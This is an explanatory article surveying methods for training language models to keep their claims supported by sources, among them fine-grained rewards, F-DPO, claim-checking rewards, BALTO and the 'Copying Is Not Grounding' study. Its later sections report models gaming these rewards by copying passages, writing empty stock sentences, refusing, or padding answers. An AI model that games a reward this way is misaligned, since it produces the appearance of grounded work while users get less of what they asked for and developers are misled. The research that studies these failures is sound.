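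In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers highlight the errors in a single answer instead of giving an overall verdict. Each prompt came with passages that held the information needed for the answer. Workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that were wrong or that the passages did not support. They also noted missing information.

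The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The factuality model reads the question, the passages and the answer, then gives +1 to each sentence it predicts to be free of factual errors and −1 to each of the others. The relevance model does the same for parts of sentences, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. In the main experiment, the policy trained on

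reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

The policy receives a factuality reward at the end of each sentence, so the reward comes soon after any mistake. Ordinary RLHF gives a single reward at the end of the answer.

In the polished answer about the bridge, a worker would highlight the remark about road salt. If the reward model learns to do the same, it gives the first sentence −1 and the second +1, for a total of 0. It gives the plain answer's three sentences +3, or 1.5 after weighting. Some of that lead comes from the plain answer having more sentences, since it would score only 1.0 if it were written as two. The −1 also applies to the polished answer's whole first sentence, including the correct date.

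For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another policy on the same workers' ordinary preferences between pairs of answers. People then checked the answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on separate rewards made the fewest factual errors, but ordinary preference training also greatly reduced them. The factuality reward model classified 74.9% of the starting model's sentences as error-free, compared with 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 81.6% with the separate rewards. This measure favours the last policy, which was trained on the same reward model, but the three models ranked in the same order in the human check.

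The labelling conditions may explain why InstructGPT's preference training, by contrast, made invented details more common. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first, whereas these workers had the relevant passages, based their preferences on the errors they could find, and spent about six minutes on each question. Ordinary preferences can apparently reveal a good deal about how well an answer is supported if raters have the source and look for errors.

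Workers still agreed with one another more about each type of error than about which answer was better overall. The completeness reward model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. The factuality model's 77.8% accuracy isn't directly comparable because it classified sentences rather than ranking pairs.

When the team removed the factuality reward and kept the rewards for relevance and completeness, the share of error-free sentences on a separate set of questions fell to 64.0%, below the starting model's 73.5%. The policy had learned to answer without using the passages.

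The factuality reward's mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased the passages heavily, so a policy may score higher by copying the source. When raters compared overall quality, they preferred the policy with separate rewards on 30.5% of questions and the one with an ordinary reward on 24.5%, and called the rest ties. With 200 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Giving the judge a search engine

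In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking facts up would make an AI judge more accurate. They took 100 factual questions, such as what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and had GPT-4o mini write two similar answers to each. They planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other.

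Three people judged every pair. They chose the answer without planted errors in about 63% of their verdicts, chose the one with errors in 19%, and called a tie in 18%. Excluding ties, they were correct 76.83% of the time.

The judge with search is a language model that first decides whether fact-checking would be useful for the two answers. If so, it splits each answer into claims and rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own. It then searches the web for support, by default up to three times per claim. Finally, it reads the results for both answers together and picks the better answer.

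With a simple prompt asking for the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, and the search procedure raised this to 81%. With the more elaborate ArenaHard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored 78% without search and 80% with it. On 100 pairs, a two-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

A better prompt therefore achieved most of what search did. GPT-4o had probably learned many of the facts in training, since the questions were about well-known subjects, and writing its own answer gave it something to compare the two answers with. No prompt would help a judge recall facts it had never learned, such as why a particular footbridge closed last month.

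When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the fixed steps, its accuracy did not noticeably improve, and with the ArenaHard prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The full system lowered accuracy on general chat and safety questions by up to two points. In nine of the 30 failures that the team examined, the system had used the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two answers to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal.

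Tools helped more with programming, where the judge could run the code. On hard problems, this raised the score with the ArenaHard prompt from 38% to 72%. Without running the code, the judge did worse than chance because it tended to choose GPT-4's faulty programs over correct ones. A test run usually gives a clear result, whereas a judge has to interpret a web page and decide whether to believe it.

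The factual test measures how well a judge finds errors. It doesn't measure whether the judge would give a known error more weight than better prose, because the same model wrote both answers in much the same style. Style corrections address the weighting problem but barely improve error detection. A judge comparing the bridge answers has to find errors and give them more weight than better prose.

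The judge also has to check claims against the right source. If a report on the web blames road salt for the corrosion, a judge that searches the web will pass the polished answer. A judge meant to enforce faithfulness should check the claim against the council's notice instead.

### Choosing the winner by counting claims

A developer can also count how many of each answer's claims have support, instead of asking which answer is better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built training pairs this way in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, using a method called FactTune. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model trained for fact-checking compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article.

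Each biography's score was its factual precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the chosen answer. Ten biographies make up to 45 pairs, and no human had to judge any of them. The team then trained the model on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

A second version scored claims without a reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and the team sampled 20 answers from a language model. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, on the theory that a model is probably guessing if its answers to the same question vary widely.

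The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on people who did not appear in the training data. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own RLHF version of the model.

| Model | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 |
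| FactTune, confidence scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 |

The same kind of automatic checker produced these figures and the training scores, so the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave people the relevant Wikipedia articles and asked them to count errors in the output of another model, Llama-1 7B. By their count, the share of correct facts rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers, so the improvement was real, at least for subjects with a good Wikipedia article. The trained models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, much like the plain answer about the bridge.

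Factual precision ranks the two bridge answers correctly, scoring the polished one 0.75 and the plain one 1. But the answer "It closed on 3 March" also scores 1, so it would beat an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim. Precision ignores coverage, which is how much of the requested information an answer contains.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined two sets of preference pairs to try to keep answers useful. One set rewarded following instructions in the usual way. The other rewarded factual precision, but only for requests that need facts, which excluded requests such as a story about a pig on the moon. For each factual request, the model wrote several answers, and those with the highest and lowest precision formed a pair. The team discarded the pair if the two answers' scores for following instructions differed by more than half a point on a five-point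 scale.

They applied this to Llama-2 70B and made a similar change to supervised fine-tuning. Compared with standard training, the full method raised precision on biographies from 42.3% to 47.9%, and a GPT-4 judge found the two models about equally helpful. When they used the factual pairs alone after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard one.

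### When a better-supported winner does harm

An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that the source of the winning answer also matters. Giving Llama-2 7B relevant retrieved text raised its factual precision on biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then built pairs in which a biography written with retrieval beat one written without it. One would expect DPO on these pairs to make the model more accurate.

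Instead, precision fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 34.9 errors, up from 22.0. When the model trained on its own biographies, ranked by precision, precision rose slightly to 41.6%. The team attributes the drop to facts in the retrieved biographies that the model didn't know. They argue that training taught it to write in that kind of detail, which it had to make up without retrieval. The model may also have learned other differences between the two kinds of biography, since every winner came from one source and every loser from the other.

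The same kind of pair carries less risk when it trains a reward model. A reward model only scores answers, so an unfamiliar fact in the winner doesn't teach it to invent facts of its own. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ranked an answer written with search results above one written without them, and ranked both above a version into which ChatGPT had inserted believable errors. Training pushed the winner's score at least 0.25 above the loser's. Rosset and colleagues also had people judge each type of pair, and dropped any type for which the judges chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. They did not then train a policy.

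The danger should also be smaller for questions like the one about the bridge. The council's notice is in the prompt, so the policy can learn to take its facts from there.

Another drawback of comparing whole answers is that the losing answer may contain correct sentences. If the polished answer loses, DPO makes its correct sentence about the repair time less likely along with the sentence about salt. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect, then training only on the winner's correct sentences and the loser's incorrect ones. It would not penalize the sentence about the repair time, but it would still penalize the closing date, which is in the same sentence as the claim about salt.

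### Flipping the label and adding a margin

FactTune and FLAME generate new answers and rank them, while *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects existing preference pairs. Its method, F-DPO, starts by using GPT-4o mini to give every answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination.

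F-DPO then compares the two labels in each pair and swaps the answers if only the chosen one has a hallucination. Otherwise, it keeps the original preference. In the bridge example, the polished answer has h = 1 and the plain one has h = 0, so F-DPO flips the 62% of preferences that favoured the polished answer, making the plain answer the preferred one in every pair.

Flipping gives support priority over every other quality, but only when the labels differ. If both answers contain a hallucination, the raters' preference stands, even if one has a single unsupported detail and the other is wrong throughout. An answer that only makes up road salt as the cause gets h = 1, and so does one that makes up the date, the cause and the repair time.

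The last step changes the DPO loss. For each pair, let

m = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the chosen answer. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(βm). F-DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β(m − λ × Δh))

where Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen one's. After flipping, Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. The extra term λ is the margin, and Chaduvula and colleagues set it to 100.

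A margin of 100 keeps the pairs it applies to pushing on m at nearly full strength long after their push under ordinary DPO would have become negligible. It does not make support a hundred times as important as style. The strength of a pair's push is proportional to σ(−βm) in ordinary DPO and to σ(β(λ − m)) with the margin. With β = 0.1 and m starting at 0, the bridge pair's push has an initial strength of 0.5 in ordinary DPO and almost 1 in F-DPO. By the time m reaches 50, it is 0.007 in ordinary DPO but still 0.993 with the margin. With the margin, it falls to half only at m = 100, when training has multiplied the odds of the plain answer over the polished one by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. This also fits the team's finding that values of λ above 100 added little, since the strength can't exceed 1.

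The team started with about 80,000 Skywork pairs and added answers with planted errors. The final training set had 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them a factual answer beat a hallucinated one. The team trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored their answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and any answer scoring below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rate for three of the models.

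| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.424 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.302 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| DPO with flipping only | 0.280 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| DPO with the margin only | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| F-DPO (both) | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.068 |

Qwen3-8B showed the largest improvement, with its hallucination rate falling from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered the rate to 0.302, so the further drop to 0.084 is a fairer measure of F-DPO's contribution. All seven models hallucinated less after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO, but the smallest Gemma model still had a higher rate than before any of this training (0.116 compared with 0.098).

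Flipping alone did surprisingly little for Qwen3-8B, and the margin did much more. The formula suggests why the margin can work without flipping. When the hallucinated answer in a pair won, Δh is −1, so the margin adds 100 to m instead of subtracting it. At β = 0.1, the pair then has almost no effect on training. Training therefore ignores the misleading pairs and concentrates on those that a factual answer won. Adding flipping makes the ignored pairs useful as well.

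### The cost of checking, and of checking badly

Checking answers by hand is slow. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, workers spent about six minutes per question either marking the errors in one answer or comparing four answers. Tian and colleagues cite a professional fact-checking project that took about nine minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies. At that rate, checking their own 2,960 training biographies would have taken 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000, and checking the 90,000 answers in the F-DPO dataset would have taken 13,500 hours.

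Automatic labels are easy to produce, but their errors carry over into the preferences. Suppose a labeller flags 80% of polished answers like the one about the bridge and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones, and suppose these mistakes are independent of each other and of the raters' choices. After flipping, the polished answer wins only 15% of the pairs instead of 62%. But if the labeller catches 20% of the unsupported claims, roughly the figure Cecil and Freedman reported for individual annotators, the polished answer still wins 52%. With ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, that small advantage would raise the share of polished answers from 30% to 46%.

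The labels can also measure something other than whether the evidence supports an answer. In the F-DPO labelling prompt, GPT-4o mini is asked to flag answers for unsupported claims, vague reasoning or missing critical facts. If someone asks what corroded the cables, "The notice doesn't say" is the faithful answer, but a labeller applying the prompt strictly could flag it as incomplete. A policy trained on such labels may learn to avoid admitting that the evidence lacks an answer.

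### Who grades the result?

GPT-4o mini labelled the F-DPO training data and also graded the trained models, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to produce answers that it overrates. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8, which supports the grades in general but does not rule out this problem.

The F-DPO examples show the grader mixing factuality with other qualities. One prompt asked for help bypassing an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO went along with the request, and the grader gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model declined and received 9. Declining was the better response, but the difference in scores has little to do with hallucination.

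Tests on other questions gave mixed results. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no AI grader, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% after F-DPO and fell to 47.2% after ordinary DPO. But on AlpacaEval's 805 general prompts, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, the model that improved most on the team's own test, rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or about ten more hallucinated answers. Both rates are low, so the model may have had few chances to hallucinate on these prompts.

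Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem with a different check in *RLearner-LLM*. They trained models to explain the answers to exam questions in biology, medicine and law. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, scored how strongly each explanation implied the correct answer. Used alone, this score rewarded short snippets that repeated the answer, so the team combined it with a second language model's rating of the explanation's quality and built the preference pairs from the combined score.

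Entailment scores improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, sometimes several-fold. But the team acknowledges that the entailment model used for evaluation had also scored the training pairs. On one biology course, Qwen3-8B scored 0.182 when trained with the combined score, compared with 0.142 and 0.137 when trained with either part alone, but it had scored 0.196 before any preference training.

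Another problem is that the score measures whether the explanation implies the answer, while faithfulness requires a source to imply the explanation. The polished explanation about the bridge does imply that corrosion closed it, so the claim about road salt would not lower its score. To detect that this claim is unsupported, the entailment model would have to test whether the council's notice implies each claim in the explanation.

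GPT-4o mini, used as a separate judge, rated the trained Qwen model's explanations above those of its starting version in 95 of 100 comparisons, but rated its own explanations above the trained model's, also in 95 of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute the second result to the judge's bias towards longer answers. It could equally mean that GPT-4o mini wrote better explanations or is biased towards its own writing, and the comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities without a separate check of the claims.

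## How does a reward that checks each claim work?

FactTune scored a fixed set of answers before training began. A developer can instead score each new answer as the policy writes it and use the score as the reward in PPO or GRPO. Computing a claim-level reward usually takes four steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a search finds evidence for each one, a checker (usually another language model) labels each claim as supported or not, and a formula combines the labels into a number.

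Given the council's notice as evidence, the checker should label three of the four claims in the polished answer about the bridge as supported. The developer still has to decide how much to reward an answer with three of its four claims supported.

### Splitting and checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure for biographies in *FActScore*. InstructGPT splits a biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. A retriever finds passages in Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to judge each fact true or false. The FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

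FActScore gives every fact equal weight and does not measure coverage. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. For each of three models, at least one version of the automatic checker came within two points of the human score, but no version did so for all three.

SAFE, from 2024, extended the procedure to other subjects and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references, such as "he", and drops claims that seem irrelevant. But *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". In a reward, each of these would count as much as a substantial claim.

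Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor reads each sentence alongside its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to without a separate step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and gives the checker up to ten results. Three people compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

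Checking each claim takes time, and training needs thousands of rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a VeriScore reward takes an average of 33 searches and nearly four minutes when the steps run one after another, or 11 seconds when they run in parallel.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the average time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model spread over 32 GPUs. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, their reward is

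reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × relevance

The first term is close to factual precision. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and lowers the scores of very short answers. For example, "It closed on 3 March" scores 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the plain bridge answer and 3/5 for the polished one. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Relevance is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

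The team added the relevance term after seeing answers like one about Leon Wildes. When asked who he was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then offered information on immigration law instead. It listed many correct facts about the subject, so the answer scored well for both precision and detail.

The weight λ determines whether a short, fully supported answer beats a longer one with some unsupported claims. The table leaves out relevance and uses natural logarithms.

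| Reward | Short answer (4 of 4 supported) | Long answer (12 of 16 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| No detail term (λ = 0) | 0.800 | 0.706 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.816 | 0.732 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.962 |

At λ = 0.1, eight more supported claims almost exactly offset four unsupported ones. The relevance term can also change which answer scores higher. With μ = 0.1 and no detail term, the long answer wins by 0.806 to 0.800 if the judge prefers only that answer to the starting model's.

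Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The table shows averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
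| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding detail without the relevance term improved both factual measures but made the answers less helpful, because the policy padded them with general facts. The team's main model was rewarded only for precision and relevance, yet its answers still became more detailed. DPO on pairs chosen by the same kind of check reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

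VeriScore was used for both the reward and the final measurements, although different models did the checking. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so some of the gain in precision may come from the policy adapting to VeriScore's quirks.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. An answer gets 0 if the checker finds that anything in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

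The short answer with four supported claims gets a reward of 1. The long one gets 0 if the documents contradict any of its four unsupported claims, but 1 if the documents don't mention those claims. The polished answer about the bridge would also get 1, since nothing in the council's notice rules out road salt. Binary RAR can discourage factual errors, but it can't make a model keep to claims its source supports.

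The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on real users' requests. Across two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a policy trained on VeriScore had 40.6%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the policy had mostly dropped incorrect claims.

Training with Binary RAR barely changed the AlpacaEval score, from 54.7% to 53.9%, but training with VeriScore lowered it to 42.2%. The team concludes that graded rewards are easier to exploit than binary ones. However, its VeriScore reward apparently had no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also saw answers become less helpful without one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Binary RAR beats a graded reward that includes relevance. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained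 several models with each reward. Each added about 6.5 points to Llama-3.1-8B's factuality score but almost nothing to Qwen3-4B's or Qwen3-8B's.

Binary RAR also gives the full reward to an answer that contains almost no information. Only the KL penalty discourages such answers. In one test with β = 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

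*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines an all-or-nothing reward with claim-by-claim checking. An answer gets 1 only if the evidence supports every claim. This rule puts long answers at a disadvantage. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with four claims passes 81% of the time and one with 16 claims passes 44% of the time. To counter this, the method deducts up to 0.2 from answers with little detail.

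Answers got shorter despite the deduction. On questions about a supplied text, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. Adjusted for accuracy, the number of supported claims per answer fell from about 7.1 to 3.9.

### A fixed cost per claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, charge the policy a fixed cost, ε, for every claim:

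reward = S − ε × T

With the paper's setting of ε = 0.6, the short answer scores 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 and the long one scores 12 − 9.6 = 2.4, so the long answer wins despite its four unsupported claims. Each supported claim adds 0.4 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being supported.

With S / (T + 1), by contrast, the threshold is the answer's current score. Another claim would improve the short answer only if it had more than an 80% chance of being supported, but the threshold for the long one is only about 71%. A precision reward therefore discourages additions most when the answer is already accurate, whereas a fixed penalty applies the same threshold to every claim. If ε is too high, the policy stops making uncertain claims. At ε = 1, a supported claim adds nothing and an unsupported one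 subtracts a full point, and Liu and Wang found that the policy left out more of the relevant facts.

Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list its claims with a confidence level for each, and a separate step then turns the list into an answer. They first taught the model the format, then used DPO to match its confidence to the checker's labels, and finally applied the fixed-penalty reward with GRPO. An off-topic or badly formed list received a reward of −1. On the three main benchmarks, 84.4%, 90.2% and 65.9% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1% for the model by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

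Liu and Wang took those comparison figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Liu and Wang checked claims their own model had listed, whereas VeriScore had to extract the other model's claims from ordinary prose. Confidence training added 4.4 to 15.5 points, and the fixed-cost reward in the next and last stage added only 0.4 to 1.9.

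### One score for good and bad sentences

Even with perfect labels, a single score for the whole answer is an imprecise training signal. GRPO applies the gap between an answer's reward and its group's average to every token. Suppose the long answer scores 0.706 in a group that averages 0.6. Training makes all of its tokens more likely, including those in the four unsupported claims. If the group averages 0.8, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in the 12 supported claims.

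Over many answers these mistakes partly cancel out, because unsupported claims appear more often in low-scoring answers. But the signal is noisy, especially when errors make up a small part of each answer. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on financial questions that came with source documents. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination.

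Sentence-level rewards, like those of Wu, Hu and colleagues, reduce the problem but still penalise the correct date in the polished answer's first sentence. BALTO goes down to individual tokens. Its checker labels each claim against the source, then picks out the smallest part of each unsupported claim that makes it wrong. If an answer has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, training uses these values in place of a single score:

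- −1 for each wrong token
- N⁻ / N⁺ for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for every other token

The checker might mark the seven words "years of exposure to winter road salt" in the polished answer as wrong and 21 other words as supported. If each word is one token, the seven get −1 each and the 21 get +1/3 each. The total is zero, so training shifts probability from the unsupported words to the supported ones instead of discouraging the whole answer. If an answer contains no errors, every token gets 0, so adding safe facts doesn't increase the reward.

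Li and colleagues compared BALTO with a version of GRPO that gives each answer one score, based on the share of its claims that are correct. Faithfulness here is the share of answers with no hallucination, and informativeness is the share that keep enough of the information in the starting model's answer. The results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | RAGTruth: faithful (%) | RAGTruth: informative (%) | Financial questions: faithful (%) | Financial questions: informative (%) |
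|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | reference | 34.6 | reference |
| One score per answer | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO was the most faithful method on all three benchmarks and for both model sizes, but its answers still lost a lot of information. Li and colleagues also multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get a combined score. The untrained Qwen3-4B had a higher combined score than every trained version on two of the three benchmarks, although it had the advantage of counting as 100% informative by definition.

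On the financial questions, penalising whole claims instead of only their wrong words cut faithfulness from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. Removing the positive values for supported tokens lowered both measures further.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to preserve writing quality, also locates unsupported passages but turns them into one score for the whole answer. An answer with no unsupported passages scores 1 plus a reward for its writing. Any other answer gets no writing reward and a penalty equal to the unsupported share of its text, so the polished bridge answer would score about −0.19.

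With Qwen3-4B, HARPO cut the share of hallucinated summaries from 7.3% to 1.1% and raised a creative-writing score from 17.0% to 27.5%. Averaging the two rewards left 3.7% of summaries hallucinated. The same reward model guided training and measured these hallucination rates, so it would have missed the same errors both times.

### When the checker finds no evidence

A checker often finds nothing that either supports or contradicts a claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google's results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the undecided claims "unsupported", but only 16 of these 144 claims had any evidence against them, including 7 undecided claims on which the search results conflicted. These 2024 figures rest on search snippets, so a checker that reads whole pages might settle more of the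 undecided claims.

Penalising a claim for lack of evidence makes sense when the user supplies the source, as with the council's notice. But on the open web, a lack of evidence may only mean that the search failed. One claim in the study by Song and colleagues was that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it. Penalising such claims in training gives the policy an incentive to avoid true but poorly documented facts.

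Claims about how two facts are connected are especially hard to check. A search may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and was famous as a martial artist, without confirming that the win "solidified" his reputation. Another search may show that the council salts its roads and that the cables corroded, but not that the salt caused the corrosion.

Binary RAR has the opposite problem, because it accepts a claim unless the documents contradict it. When Liu and Wang teach the model confidence, they aim for about 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 if it goes against the claim, but their final reward uses only a yes-or-no label.

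Wrongly penalising supported text may do more harm than missing an error. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting BALTO's labels on the financial questions. When they hid 20% of the wrong tokens from training, the combined score fell from 53.6 to 48.7. When they marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, it fell to 33.2. In a check of 90 answers against human labels, BALTO's checker caught 92% of the hallucinated claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinated. Because the checker flags only a small part of most answers, these false alarms affect a much smaller share of the supported text than the 20% mislabelled in the experiment.

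## How do models raise a support reward without better grounding?

A policy can easily raise its score even when the checker never makes a mistake. It can copy sentences from the source, write sentences with almost no content, or decline to answer. Grounding means writing claims of its own that the source supports, and none of these methods improves that.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied these shortcuts in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search supplies passages and the model answers from them. The researchers prompted the models to use only the passages and to answer in their own words. The training reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, judged to be supported by the passages.

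### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words are copied, and as authored otherwise.

A copied sentence mostly repeats the passage, so it is nearly always supported. The exceptions are mainly sentences that add an error to the copied wording and sentences that the checker misjudges. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers, the checker marked as unsupported 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. People labelling answers in another dataset, RAGTruth, found errors in 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker's mistakes alone don't explain the gap.

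The effect on the reward follows from simple counting. Suppose that a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, and that the passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones. Then the reward is

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

As long as s_c is larger than s_a, a model can raise R by replacing its own sentences with copied ones, even if the sentences it still writes are no more reliable than before.

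With s_a = 0.85 and s_c = 0.96, which are round numbers close to those for Qwen3.5-9B, a model that copies four sentences in ten gets a reward of 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894. If it copies eight in ten, the reward is 0.938. To get the same reward while copying only four in ten, it would have to raise s_a to about 0.92 by making half as many errors in its own sentences, which is probably much harder to learn than copying more.

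Best-of-N selection has the same bias. When Pham and colleagues tried it with eight answers per question, the chosen answers contained more copied text than average for every model and dataset they tested.

### What training does with the shortcut

The table shows the results when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA. Empty sentences are authored sentences that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives them as a share of supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

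| Training | Reward | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

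Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum of 100 by raising the share of copied words from 38.8% to 72.8% and cutting the average answer from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of answers had no sentence that the model had written itself. Exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, so the answers also contained less of what the questions asked for.

Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8, by settling on stock sentences, most often "A film was made" and "A song was released". It copied very little, and its exact match was 0.5%.

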